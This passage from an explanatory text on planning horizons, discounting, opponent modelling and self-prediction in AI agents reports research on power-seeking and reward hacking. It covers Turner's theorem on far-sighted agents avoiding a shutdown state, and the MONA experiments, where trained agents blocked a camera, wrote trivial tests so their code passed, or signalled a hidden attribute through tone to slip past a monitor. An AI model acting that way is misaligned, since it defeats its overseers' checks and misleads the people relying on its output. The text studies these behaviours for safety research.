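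In the test environment, TwoRoom, a dot moves around two rooms joined by a door. The environment has no randomness. A planner uses the cross-entropy method to find actions whose predicted final encoding is close to the encoding of a goal image. It carries out each whole plan before making another.

Singh compared three trained models: the one released by LeWorldModel's developers, an early one of his own that had received incomplete information about the actions, and a corrected one. He tested each on the same 50 tasks with goals 25 frames ahead in a recording, and the same 50 with goals 100 frames ahead. On his measure of one-step error, predicting that nothing will move scores 1, and higher scores are worse.

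| Model | One-step error | Near goals reached | Far goals reached, 50 steps allowed | Far goals reached, 150 steps allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's early model | 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| Released model | 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| Singh's corrected model | 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 26% |
| Random actions | – | 18% | 0% | 2% |

The more accurate models did better on near goals, but the least accurate model, an early one, did much better on far goals. Singh writes that picking the model with the lowest one-step error would have meant picking the worst of the three for long-range planning. His own figures rank that model second, ahead of the released model, though the difference between those two is too small to be statistically reliable with 50 tasks. The model with the lowest error still reached far fewer distant goals than the early model, and that difference is unlikely to be due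 to chance.

The two more accurate models failed by going too far. With 50 steps, they finished on average 117 and 123 units from the goal, in an arena about 192 units across, while random actions finished 111 units away. Singh tentatively suggests that an accurate model sharpens the differences between plans, so the planner chooses nearly the largest movements available. The score depends only on where the plan ends, so overshooting on the way isn't penalised. By the same reasoning, a vaguer model would lead to more moderate movements. He hasn't tested this explanation.

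The result may also have nothing to do with accuracy, because the two models that overshot predict from three frames at a time, while the early model predicts from one. Singh trained each model only once, so a different random start might change the ranking, and he tested them on a single toy task. Such results can be fragile. In another experiment, which he had registered in advance, one model reached goals in the same room 39 percentage points more often than equally distant goals in the other room, but the difference disappeared when he repeated the test with a different model.

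To find out whether accuracy or the number of frames caused the overshooting, someone would have to train models that differ in only one of the two. Singh's budget covered four training runs, at about six dollars each.

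## How far ahead to plan

Planning further ahead lets an agent account for consequences that arrive late. The delivery robot that looked only five steps ahead took the ramp because it didn't foresee the repair bill, which came after ten. But each extra step takes more computation and adds a prediction that could be wrong. Singh's more accurate models guided a planner well to near goals but badly to far ones. A shorter horizon may also be safer, because an agent that plans far ahead has more to gain from evading human oversight.

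An agent's horizon can mean the number of steps it simulates or how far into the future rewards still count. The second, called the effective horizon, is roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The "time horizon" that the evaluation organisation METR publishes for AI models measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take a skilled person, rather than how many steps ahead the model looks.

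### How the discount factor reverses a choice

*Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) gives two small examples in which an agent chooses once between a left and a right path. In both, the left path gives an immediate reward of 10. In the "jackpot" fork, the right path gives a reward of 200 after four steps, so it is worth $200\gamma^4$. In the "hazard" fork, the right path gives a reward of 50 after one step and a penalty of 50 one step later, so it is worth $50\gamma - 50\gamma^2$.

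| $\gamma$ | Effective horizon (steps) | Left path | Right path, jackpot fork | Right path, hazard fork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.3 | 10 | 0.3 | 8.0 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 10 | 5.1 | 12.0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 10 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 10 | 48.0 | 10.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 131.2 | 4.5 |

In the jackpot fork, the agent switches from left to right when $\gamma$ passes about 0.47. Its effective horizon is then only about two steps, but the jackpot is large enough to affect the choice even though it is further away.

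In the hazard fork, the agent's choice changes twice as $\gamma$ increases. With a very low $\gamma$, it goes left because it gives the gain of 50 little weight. Between about 0.28 and 0.72, it goes right because it gives the gain more weight but still discounts the later loss too heavily. Above 0.72, it goes left again. Looking slightly further ahead can therefore lead an agent to a worse choice, which it corrects only by looking further still.

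Past some point, a longer horizon no longer changes which policy is optimal. *POMRL* (Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues, 2022) cites David Blackwell's 1962 result that the same policy stays optimal for all discount factors above some threshold. The threshold is about 0.72 for the hazard fork and about 0.47 for the jackpot fork. An agent with an accurate model loses nothing by planning with that discount factor instead of a higher one, but it usually can't find the threshold without solving the problem. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari look for features of an environment that limit the loss from planning over too short a horizon with an accurate model. Some depend only on the rewards and others only on the transitions.

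The best horizon also varies between tasks. Samiei and colleagues trained simple model-free agents with ten discount factors on three grid-world tasks. The agents were best at collecting 40 scattered rewards when their effective horizons were 16 to 32 steps. When they had to reach a distant goal past patches of lava, any horizon from 32 to 512 steps worked well. When they had to reach a large reward that disappeared after a time limit, they did best with a horizon of 128 steps. The researchers then built an agent that kept a separate set of values for each discount factor and learned how to weight them. It collected the disappearing reward in every run, but in five runs it gave most weight to discount factors that did worse on that task.

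### Short horizons and scarce data

With a model learned from limited experience, a shorter horizon can lead to better choices even with unlimited computation. Suppose the delivery robot can drop a parcel nearby for a reward of 5, or carry it through five doors, one per step, for a reward of 10. It has tried each door once and found all five open, so its model treats them as always open. In fact, each is open 80% of the time, independently of the others, and a closed door prevents delivery. The chance of getting through all five is $0.8^5$, or 33%, so the long route is worth about 3.

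If the robot plans with $\gamma = 0.99$, it values the long route at $10 \times 0.99^5 = 9.5$ and takes it. With $\gamma = 0.85$, it values the route at $10 \times 0.85^5 = 4.4$ and correctly drops the parcel nearby. The lower discount factor has roughly the same effect as allowing for closed doors. If the doors were always open, using the lower factor would be a mistake, since the robot would give up about 4.5 on every trip.

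Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, worked out when this trade is a good one. They separate the true discount factor, which determines how good a policy really is, from the one the agent plans with. The agent estimates its model from $n$ tries of every action in every state, finds the best policy for that model using $\gamma$, and follows it in the real environment. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$ and the agent knows the reward function, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

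$$\text{loss} \;\le\; \underbrace{\frac{\gamma_{\text{true}} - \gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{true}})(1-\gamma)}\,R}_{\text{short-sightedness}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{2R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,|\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}}_{\text{model error}}$$

The loss is the value that the agent gives up compared with the best possible policy, in the state where the gap is largest. The short-sightedness term equals $(H - h)R$, where $H$ is the true effective horizon and $h$ is the one used for planning. This is the most reward that the shorter sum can leave out. The term shrinks as $\gamma$ rises and reaches zero when the agent plans with the true discount factor.

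The model-error term grows with $\gamma$, partly because it contains $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, as the simulation lemma does. It also contains $|\Pi_\gamma|$, the number of policies that could be optimal for the given rewards under some set of transition probabilities. At $\gamma = 0$ there is only one such policy (if no rewards tie), because the agent takes the highest immediate reward whatever happens next. Jiang and colleagues prove that raising $\gamma$ never rules out any of these policies, and that near $\gamma = 1$ there are at least $|A|^{|S|-2}$ of them. With ten states and two actions, that is 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. When there are more candidates, it is more likely that a bad one looks good in a flawed model, much as the optimizer's curse gets worse with more options.

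An example has ten states, two actions, rewards up to 1, a true discount factor of 0.99 and $\delta = 0.05$. The agent has tried every action 100,000 times in every state, and all 1,024 policies count as candidates throughout.

| Planning horizon $h$ | $\gamma$ | Short-sightedness | Model error | Bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.1 | 98 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 90 | 1.7 | 92 |
| 30 | 0.967 | 70 | 15 | 85 |
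| 100 | 0.99 | 0 | 165 | 165 |

The bound is lowest at a horizon of about 30 steps. By this calculation, the best horizon grows with the square root of $n$, so four times as much data doubles it. But a limit of 85 guarantees very little, because no policy can lose more than 100 here.

The experiments are better evidence than the bound. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments of this size, with a true discount factor of 0.99, and built models from 5 to 50 random walks of ten steps each. As $\gamma$ rose, the resulting policies kept improving according to the estimated model, but in the real environment they improved and then got worse, which is the usual pattern of overfitting. With more data, the best $\gamma$ was higher.

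Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the experiment and again found that intermediate values worked best. They also calculated the bound for these environments. With as little data as the experiments used, the bound is lowest at $\gamma = 0$, which would mean ignoring the future. It correctly implies that a lower $\gamma$ can help, but the value it gives is far too low.

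They then kept the full horizon and had the planner assume that a random action would sometimes replace the one it chose. This also prevents an agent from fitting its policy too closely to a flawed model. A moderate amount of noise worked best, and the best amount fell as the data grew, almost a mirror image of the results for $\gamma$. A short horizon is therefore one of several ways to stop a planner from relying on incorrect details in its model.

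Both experiments used tiny random environments, where rewards are everywhere and an agent rarely needs a long plan. In the jackpot fork, an agent planning with $\gamma = 0.4$ would miss nearly all the reward, however little data it had. Khetarpal and colleagues suggest starting with a short horizon and lengthening it as the agent learns. Their agent faces a series of similar tasks and uses what it learned from earlier ones to improve its model of the next, so it can plan further ahead with the same amount of new data.

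### Six steps or twenty

One test in *HaM-World* changed only the number of steps that its cross-entropy planner simulates, normally six, without retraining the models.

| Task | Score at 6 steps | Best length tested | Best score | Score at 20 steps | Change from 6 to 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole (swing up and balance a pole) | 58.9 | 12 | 63.6 | 61.7 | +4.8% |
| Cheetah (run) | 184.4 | 14 | 196.2 | 168.1 | −8.8% |
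| Reacher (touch a target) | 150.6 | 6 | 150.6 | 126.0 | −16.3% |
| Finger (spin an object) | 254.0 | 6 | 254.0 | 36.0 | −85.8% |

Planning 20 steps ahead also took 3.2 to 4.6 times as long. The developers attribute the losses to accumulating prediction error, and on the Finger task the error after 20 steps was 16 times the error after three. But some of the loss may come from the search, because a 20-step plan contains more than three times as many choices as a six-step plan, and the planner had the same number of samples to find a good one. Running the same test with a perfect simulator would show how much of the loss remains without prediction error.

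The planner could do well with six steps partly because it carries out only the first step of each plan and then replans. Xiao and colleagues built an agent that shortens its rollouts where the model is poor. It learns how much error will accumulate from each state, using the same temporal-difference method that other agents use to learn values.

The other reason is the value estimate at the end of each plan, which stands in for the steps that the planner doesn't simulate. Suppose the delivery robot is 20 steps from a delivery worth 10, with $\gamma = 0.95$. A five-step plan earns nothing, so without a value estimate every five-step plan looks equally useless. If the robot has learned that a state 15 steps from the delivery is worth $10 \times 0.95^{15} = 4.63$, a five-step plan that gets there scores

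$$0.95^5 \times 4.63 = 3.58 = 10 \times 0.95^{20}$$

which is exactly what simulating all 20 steps would give.

An error of 1 in the value estimate changes the score of a five-step plan by 0.77 and that of a 20-step plan by 0.36, so longer simulation makes the agent depend less on its learned values and more on its model. Longer simulation also helps when something changes, such as a new charge due on step 15, because learned values update slowly.

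Shortening the simulation doesn't make an agent myopic. HaM-World's developers trained its value estimate with $\gamma = 0.99$, an effective horizon of 100 steps.

### Discounting that upsets an agent's own plans

With a fixed discount factor, waiting doesn't change which of two future rewards an agent prefers. Suppose the delivery robot can earn 6 at an address it reaches after ten steps, or carry on to another and earn 10 after twelve. It compares $6\gamma^{10}$ with $10\gamma^{12}$. Each step that passes divides both numbers by $\gamma$, so if carrying on looks better at the start, it still looks better at the first address.

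Other ways of discounting don't have this property. Psychologists often describe people's and animals' choices with hyperbolic discounting, which in a simple form divides a reward $t$ steps away by $1 + t$. The robot would then compare the two deliveries like this:

| Steps already taken | 6 at the first address | 10 at the second | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6/11 = 0.55 | 10/13 = 0.77 | second |
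| 7 | 6/4 = 1.50 | 10/6 = 1.67 | second |
| 8 | 6/3 = 2.00 | 10/5 = 2.00 | tie |
| 9 | 6/2 = 3.00 | 10/4 = 2.50 | first |
| 10 | 6/1 = 6.00 | 10/3 = 3.33 | first |

The robot sets out to earn 10 and stops for 6, though it has learned nothing new on the way. If it could foresee this at the start, it would have a reason to lock itself out of the first address, but once there it would want to undo the lock. The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that when an agent discounts a reward only by how long it must wait for it, exponential discounting is the only way to avoid such reversals. Bellman's equation also relies on exponential discounting, which lets the agent's next decision use the same values that its present one assumed.

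A hard limit on the horizon is also non-exponential, because it gives full weight to everything inside the limit and none to anything outside. A robot that counts rewards up to five steps away and has no value estimate for later ones may set off for a small reward, then turn around when a larger one comes into range. Agents that mix several discount factors can have the same problem. Samiei and colleagues cite earlier work that reproduced hyperbolic discounting with a fixed mixture of ordinary discount factors.

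### Why a long horizon favours keeping options open

Suppose a robot at a junction can go left into a room where it will stay for good, or right into a hallway that leads to three other such rooms. We draw each room's reward at random between 0 and 1, and the robot receives that reward at every step it spends there. The hallway gives no reward. Going right delays the rewards by one step, so it is better when $\gamma$ times the highest reward among the three rooms exceeds the reward on the left. The highest of three such random numbers averages 0.75, so going right is better with probability $0.75\gamma$.

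The robot should go right for 74% of reward functions when $\gamma = 0.99$, and for 37.5% when $\gamma = 0.5$. A robot that gives a lot of weight to distant rewards will usually accept a delay to have more rooms to choose from. If the room on the left represents being switched off, this robot has a reason to avoid it under most goals.

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a general version. Suppose one action leads to a set of lasting outcomes, and another leads to a larger set that contains a copy of the first. If we take any reward function and shuffle its rewards among the states, then for $\gamma$ close enough to 1, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. The imbalance grows with the number of copies. They define a state's power as the average value an agent can achieve from it over many possible goals, and conclude that optimal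 policies tend to seek power. Money and computers are useful for many goals, so the same reasoning suggests that far-sighted agents will often seek them.

The theorem applies only when the environment is a finite Markov decision process that the agent can observe completely, rewards depend on states, and the agent follows an optimal policy. The larger set of outcomes must also contain a copy of the smaller one, which is hard to check outside simple examples such as a diagram of rooms. The theorem counts reward functions without considering which ones developers are likely to use, and the robot at the junction will still go left if its developer rewards it for doing so.

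Critics have mostly questioned whether the theorem's conclusions about optimal policies apply to trained agents. Training seldom finds an optimal policy, and it doesn't pick a goal at random. Turner has since warned against using the theorem to predict what training will produce, although he and Prasad Tadepalli published a further result in 2022 that covers many decision-makers that aren't optimal. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow argued in 2024 that an agent with random desires would tend to make choices that leave it more options later. He found no similar tendency towards most of the other behaviours people worry about, including acquiring resources, and thought the result only weakly supported predictions of catastrophe.

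The theorem is best read as showing that an AI could seek power even if nobody gave it a desire for power. In the room example, ordinary goals are enough once $\gamma$ is high. The theorem doesn't give the probability that any particular system will seek power, but it suggests that, as a precaution, developers should avoid training agents to give weight to the distant results of their actions.

### Training on the next step only

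An agent trained only on immediate rewards would be safe in this respect and mostly useless, because it would have no reason to start anything that pays off later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way round this. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and the work comes from Google DeepMind. An overseer judges how promising each action is for the long term, and training rewards the agent for that judgement at once:

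$$\text{ordinary training: } r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r_t + \text{approval}_t$$

The target is multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent must combine at least two steps to get a high score in a way the designer would not want. In Camera Dropbox, one of the test environments, an agent on a small grid is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when a box falls in. Each box in the hole adds 1 to the score, and each step subtracts 0.01. An agent that first blocks the camera with a box can then score twice.

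Suppose the honest route takes 5 steps and the hack takes 20. The agent then earns 0.95 for the honest route and 1.80 for the hack. Ordinary training credits the extra reward to the earlier steps, so the agent learns to block the camera. Under MONA, the agent gets −0.01 for a step towards the camera, plus whatever approval the overseer gives that step, and an overseer who wants one box in the hole has no reason to approve. MONA doesn't credit the second box's reward to the step that made it possible, so the overseer doesn't have to recognise the trick to prevent it.

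Farquhar and colleagues prove this using diagrams of cause and effect. An agent has a control incentive over something if it could raise its score by controlling it. Ordinary training creates control incentives over all later states and rewards, while MONA limits them to the present state, reward and approval. The agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action. The proof also covers only the incentives that MONA training creates, so an agent that had learned to hack elsewhere might continue to do so.

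The other two environments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, on two-step tasks. Ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward from the second step affected training on the first step.

In the programming task, the model wrote test cases for a problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on how thoroughly they checked the code. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. The model trained with MONA earned a lower training reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

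In the loan task, the model had to rewrite an application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. After ordinary training, the model conveyed nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances neutrally but cast doubt on the same finances when the applicant was English. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the model's decisions changed. The model trained with MONA ignored nationality and scored about as well as possible without it.

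The protection depends on where the approval comes from. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers calculated approval by letting a frozen copy of the model finish the job and checking the result. The hacking came back, because the model learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the frozen copy. The overseer, rather than the agent, therefore has to predict whether an action is a good idea without seeing how it turns out, and may predict badly.

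The researchers also used Camera Dropbox to test horizons between one step and the full task. With accurate approval, the agent did the job properly with a horizon of one step. When they added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to succeed, but at even longer horizons it learned to block the camera. As in the experiments on scarce data, a middle horizon could work best, but here long horizons were dangerous because the reward was flawed, not because of a fault in the agent's model.

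MONA can reduce an agent's performance, because the agent can't learn a brilliant strategy if the overseer doesn't recognise its value. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move that DeepMind's AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts thought it was a mistake until later in the game, so an overseer would probably have given it a low rating. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, for which they thought monitoring was enough, and proposed it for systems whose strategies people can no longer follow. MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step, such as writing code that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected answers.

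*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), a small follow-up, tests a trained model as the overseer. Heath started from the original project's released results, in which ordinary training led to hacking 91.5% of the time and MONA with perfect approval never did. He replaced the perfect approval with two classifiers, one estimating the chance of the intended behaviour and the other the chance of a hack. The best version never hacked, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, against 99.9% with perfect approval. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, while the original agents had about a million, and he attributes the poor result mainly to undertraining. An agent that seldom pushes one box into the hole has had little chance to learn to push in two, so the experiment doesn't yet show whether learned approval is safe.

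## Predicting other agents and oneself

An overseer who judges one step of a robot's plan has to predict what the robot will do next. The robot has to make similar predictions about the people and other robots it shares the floor with. A ramp stays the same whatever the robot plans, but a person may step aside, and another robot may be making its own predictions.

### A robot that simulates its neighbours

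*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a small wheeled robot with a "consequence engine". Every half second, the engine copies the positions of the robot and its neighbours into a simulator and simulates about 30 possible actions for 10 seconds each. It scores the results and passes the scores to the robot's ordinary controller, which avoids the dangerous actions. The number of actions depends on computing speed. The simulator runs about 600 times faster than real time, so in half a second it can simulate 300 seconds, enough for 30 actions.

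In the main example, a robot and a person are near a hole, and the person is walking towards it. The robot has four possible actions, and for each one the engine scores the danger to the robot and to the person from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | robot safe, person falls |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | both fall |
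| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | low-speed collision |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | robot safe, person falls |

A robot that considered only its own danger would turn left or stand still. Winfield and colleagues add a rule that the robot takes the action least dangerous to the person. If all its actions are equally safe for her, it takes one that is safe for itself. Here, the person's danger score is 4 if the robot goes right and 10 for each of its other three actions, so the robot goes right and bumps into her before she reaches the hole.

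Adding up the two columns would lead to the same choice here, since the collision has the lowest total, 8. But if the collision would damage the robot more, raising the robot's score to 7, the total would be 11, against 10 for standing still. A robot that minimised total danger would then let the person fall, while one that followed the rule would still step in.

The rule can also let the robot endanger itself. Suppose the person has seen the hole and will stop, so her scores are 0, 0, 4 and 0. Because the scores still differ, the rule allows any action that scores 0 for her, including driving straight into the hole. The robot needs a second rule that breaks ties by choosing the action least dangerous to itself.

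Winfield and colleagues tested the design with a virtual hole and a second robot that stood in for the person. The stand-in could avoid obstacles but couldn't detect the hole. The first robot left its course and drove in front of the stand-in, which swerved away from the hole. This worked in every run, but they don't report the number of runs. In *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (2018), Winfield reports that a humanoid version also intervened reliably over five trials.

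The robot did much worse when two stand-ins headed for the hole at once, although it had time to save at least one. According to Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014), the robot saved one in 16 of 33 runs, both in 3, and neither in 14. In the failed runs, it often set off towards one stand-in, turned towards the other, and reached neither in time. The humanoid version also changed course in three of five trials.

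Winfield, Blum and Liu (2015), in *Ethics for Autonomous Robots*, blame the failure on the robot's lack of memory, but they think that always sticking to the first decision would be just as bad. The robot also failed because it predicted its own behaviour wrongly. Each simulation had the robot carry on with the chosen action, when it would actually choose again half a second later.

### Predicting a crowd

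A later experiment compared prediction with simple reaction. In *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots*, Blum, Winfield and Hafner (2018) sent a robot down a short corridor where five others were moving. In one condition, the robot drove straight for the far end and used its infrared sensors to avoid collisions. In the other, it used a consequence engine to keep at least 22 centimetres from the other robots. They repeated the comparison 54 times with real robots and 88 times in simulation.

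| Average result | Real, reacting | Real, predicting | Simulated, reacting | Simulated, predicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time another robot was too close | 25.2% | 2.0% | 22.3% | 0.35% |
| Distance travelled | 1.93 m | 2.65 m | 1.93 m | 2.45 m |
| Time taken | 19.6 s | 31.6 s | 25.3 s | 35.8 s |

Prediction made the robot much safer, but it took about 60% longer to get through the real corridor. The comparison favoured the predicting robot. The reacting robot could not keep 22 centimetres clear, because its infrared sensors detect obstacles only a few centimetres away. The predicting robot got every robot's position from a motion-tracking system, and its simulator ran the same control program as the other robots. Brooks could fairly ask how well a reactive robot would have done with the same position data.

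Looking further ahead wouldn't necessarily have helped. In a crowded corridor, nearly every action eventually leads to a close encounter, so a robot that gave later encounters as much weight as imminent ones might find no acceptable action and stop moving. Blum and colleagues limited each simulation to between 7.5 and 15 seconds.

### What the straight-line assumption leaves out

In the test with the hole, the robot assumed that the stand-in would keep the same speed and direction. It started a new prediction every half second, which corrects for small deviations, but the assumption leaves out what the other agent knows and how it might respond.

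For example, a person walking towards a hole may have seen it. Suppose she will stop in time with probability $p$, and a collision has a danger of 4 for her either way. If the robot stands still, her expected danger is $10(1-p)$, so bumping into her is better only when

$$10(1-p) > 4, \quad\text{or}\quad p < 0.6$$

The straight-line assumption amounts to setting $p$ to zero. In some experiments, the humanoid robots partly corrected for this by calling out "danger!" to the stand-in. If the stand-in answered that it had understood, the robot changed its model of the stand-in from "irresponsible" to "responsible" and didn't intervene.

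The assumption can also fail when both agents make predictions. Winfield describes five runs in which two robots with consequence engines approached each other, each predicting that the other would go straight on. They passed without trouble in four runs. In the fifth, each turned into the other's path at the same moment, and they dodged back and forth, as pedestrians sometimes do, before getting past.

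### Predicting an agent that predicts back

An agent can replace a fixed assumption with a model that it learns from the other agent's behaviour. Researchers call this opponent modelling, even when the other agent is friendly. The agent estimates the probability $\hat\pi(b)$ of each action $b$ the other might take, and then chooses its best response, the action with the highest expected value given those estimates:

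$$a = \arg\max_a \sum_b \hat\pi(b)\, u(a,b)$$

Suppose a guard robot can watch only one of a warehouse's two doors each night. A thief takes goods worth 6 through the front door or 4 through the back, but gets nothing if the robot is watching the door he tries. Past records show that the thief tries the front 90% of the time. The expected loss per night is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 if the robot watches the front and 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 if it watches the back, so it should watch the front.

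This works until the thief realises what the guard is doing and switches to the back. A guard that predicts the switch will watch the back, and a thief who predicts that will return to the front. Each further step changes somebody's choice, so the reasoning never ends.

Economists describe such reasoning in levels. A level-0 player follows a habit, a level-1 player best responds to level 0, a level-2 player best responds to level 1, and so on. More levels aren't always better. If the thief uses the front door out of habit, a level-1 guard watches the correct door, but a level-3 guard expects a level-2 thief and watches the back.

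A Nash equilibrium ends the regress. It is a set of policies, one for each agent, in which every policy is a best response to the others, so no agent gains by reasoning one step further. Here the guard and the thief must both choose at random. If the guard watches the front with probability $g$, the thief can expect $6(1-g)$ from the front door and $4g$ from the back. These are equal at $g = 0.6$, so the thief has no reason to prefer either door. By a similar calculation, the thief chooses the front door 40% of the time. The expected loss is 2.4 a night.

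The guard can limit its average loss to 2.4 against any thief, but only by giving up the chance to exploit a predictable one. If it always watched the front, it would lose an average of 0.4 to the thief who chooses the front 90% of the time, but 4 to a thief who had noticed the guard's pattern.

That guarantee depends on the two agents having directly opposed interests. In other games, an agent that plays its part in an equilibrium relies on the others to play theirs, which assumes that they maximise their own payoffs and that everyone predicts everyone else correctly. There may also be several equilibria. For example, two robots meeting in a corridor can pass each other if both keep left or if both keep right. If one expects both to keep left and the other expects both to keep right, they block each other, even though each is playing its part in an equilibrium.

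Agents might learn to make correct predictions. Meulemans and colleagues build on a 1993 result by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer. Agents that play the same game repeatedly will come close to a Nash equilibrium if they start with a range of hypotheses about one another, update them by Bayes' rule, and best respond. The result requires a "grain of truth", meaning that each agent initially gives some probability to what the others will really do.

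This requirement is hard to meet. The guard's policy depends on which thieves it considers possible. If the thief adds the guard's real policy to its hypotheses, its best response may become one the guard hadn't considered. Adding that response to the guard's hypotheses may change the guard's policy, and so on. AIXI fails the requirement too, because its hypotheses are all computable and a world containing a second AIXI isn't computable.

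In 2015 Benja Fallenstein and colleagues found a theoretical solution called a reflective oracle, which answers questions about what programs will do, even programs that consult the same oracle. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether it is more likely than not to output 1, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". Any fixed answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers "yes" and "no" with equal probability, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, which is on the borderline, so neither answer is wrong. The guard and the thief escape their regress in the same way, by randomising. Later work used these oracles to define versions of AIXI whose hypotheses include one another.

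### Tests of agents that model others

Much simpler models are often enough for real agents. In one experiment that Winfield describes, a robot watched another robot travel to a destination and simulated the alternatives to work out what to imitate. When the other robot went round an obstacle although a direct path was open, the observer inferred that the detour was part of the goal and copied it. When the obstacle had blocked the direct path, the observer ignored the detour and went straight to the destination.

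Agents can also learn to predict others from examples. In 2018, Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues at DeepMind trained a neural network to predict the actions of simulated agents from their past behavior. The network learned to predict that an agent would act on an outdated belief after something had moved without the agent seeing it.

One of the most demanding tests was the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players negotiate in private and then move at the same time. In 2022 Meta described Cicero, a program that predicted the other players' moves from the board and their messages, then chose its own moves in response. Its predictions stayed close to how people play, because an agent that expects everyone to follow its own equilibrium can do badly against people who play differently. Over 40 online games, Cicero scored more than double the average of the human players. Diplomacy's fixed rules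 and small set of legal moves make people easier to predict there than in a hospital corridor.

An agent that correctly infers what someone believes may still fail to predict what they will do. In 2024 researchers led by Yuling Gu gave language models short stories, such as one about a shopper who picks up a sealed tube of crisps that have gone mouldy. Most of the models correctly inferred that she didn't know about the mould. But they often predicted that she would report it, when a shopper unaware of the mould would pay for the crisps.

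Other agents model how their partners learn. In the same year as Rabinowitz's work, Jakob Foerster and colleagues trained agents that accounted for how their own moves would change what the other agent learned next. Meulemans and colleagues object that such methods often assume the other agent isn't doing the same, which is false when two such agents interact.

### An agent that predicts its own choice

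The robot that turned back and forth between two stand-ins might have saved one of them if it had predicted its own next move. But an agent that can predict its choice before making it faces a logical problem.

*Embedded Agency* illustrates this with the five-and-ten problem. An agent that knows its own program can take either a five-dollar or a ten-dollar note, and it wants as much money as possible. It looks for a proof of what each choice would lead to, then takes the note with the higher proven value.

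In ordinary logic, "if A then B" counts as true whenever A is false. So if the agent will in fact take the five, the statement "if I take the ten, I get nothing" is true, in the same way that "if 2 is odd, I get nothing" is true. The agent could go wrong as follows:

1. Suppose the agent finds a proof that taking the five yields 5 and taking the ten yields 0.
2. It compares 5 with 0 and takes the five.
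3. Taking the five does yield 5, and the claim about the ten is true because the agent doesn't take it.
4. So if the statement has a proof, the statement is true.

By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, a formal system that can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true" can also prove the statement itself. The proof in the first step therefore exists, even though the argument looks circular. The prediction is self-fulfilling, like a forecast that starts a bank run. An agent that finds this proof before any other will take the five, and every step of its reasoning will have been correct.

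Using probabilities instead of proofs changes the form of the problem. The probability of an outcome given an action is

$$P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{action}) = \frac{P(\text{outcome and action})}{P(\text{action})}$$

If the agent is certain that it won't take the ten, the denominator is zero and the formula has no value. Meulemans and colleagues avoid this by requiring the agent to give every action a nonzero probability in every situation, which they call a grain of uncertainty. The agent can do this by including among its hypotheses a world where everything happens at random.

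A tiny probability makes the formula work, but the formula can still give bad answers. Suppose the delivery robot's moisture sensor shows that today is dry, so the ramp is worth 7 and the corridor 6. The robot has always chosen the corridor and expects to do so again. In its self-model, it ends up on the ramp once in a thousand trips, and in nine out of ten of those cases a steering fault sends it up the ramp and over the edge. The chance of a fall, given that it is on the ramp, is therefore 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 90.5%, and the ramp is worth 0.095 × 10 − 0.905 × 50 = −44.3. The robot avoids the ramp, which confirms its prediction about itself, and it never learns that a deliberate trip would have been fine.

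### Causal and evidential prediction

The robot mistakenly treated its own action as evidence of what had caused it. It inferred what would probably be true if it learned that it was on the ramp, and the most likely explanation was a steering fault. It could instead have predicted what would happen if it chose the ramp while everything the choice didn't affect, such as the state of its steering, stayed the same.

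In evidential decision theory, an agent chooses the action that would be the best news to learn it had taken, so it predicts outcomes with $P(\text{outcome} \mid a)$. In causal decision theory, an agent chooses by what its action would cause, so it uses $P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{do}(a))$, where "do" means that the action is set from outside and so carries no information about its causes.

The steering fault example favours the causal approach. Defenders of evidential decision theory can reply that the robot hadn't used all its evidence. If it can check its steering, or can tell that it is deliberating normally, it already knows there is no fault, and it learns nothing more by choosing the ramp. This reply works only if the agent can observe enough about itself.

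The prisoner's dilemma is a harder case for causal decision theory. Two agents each choose to cooperate or defect, without communicating. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

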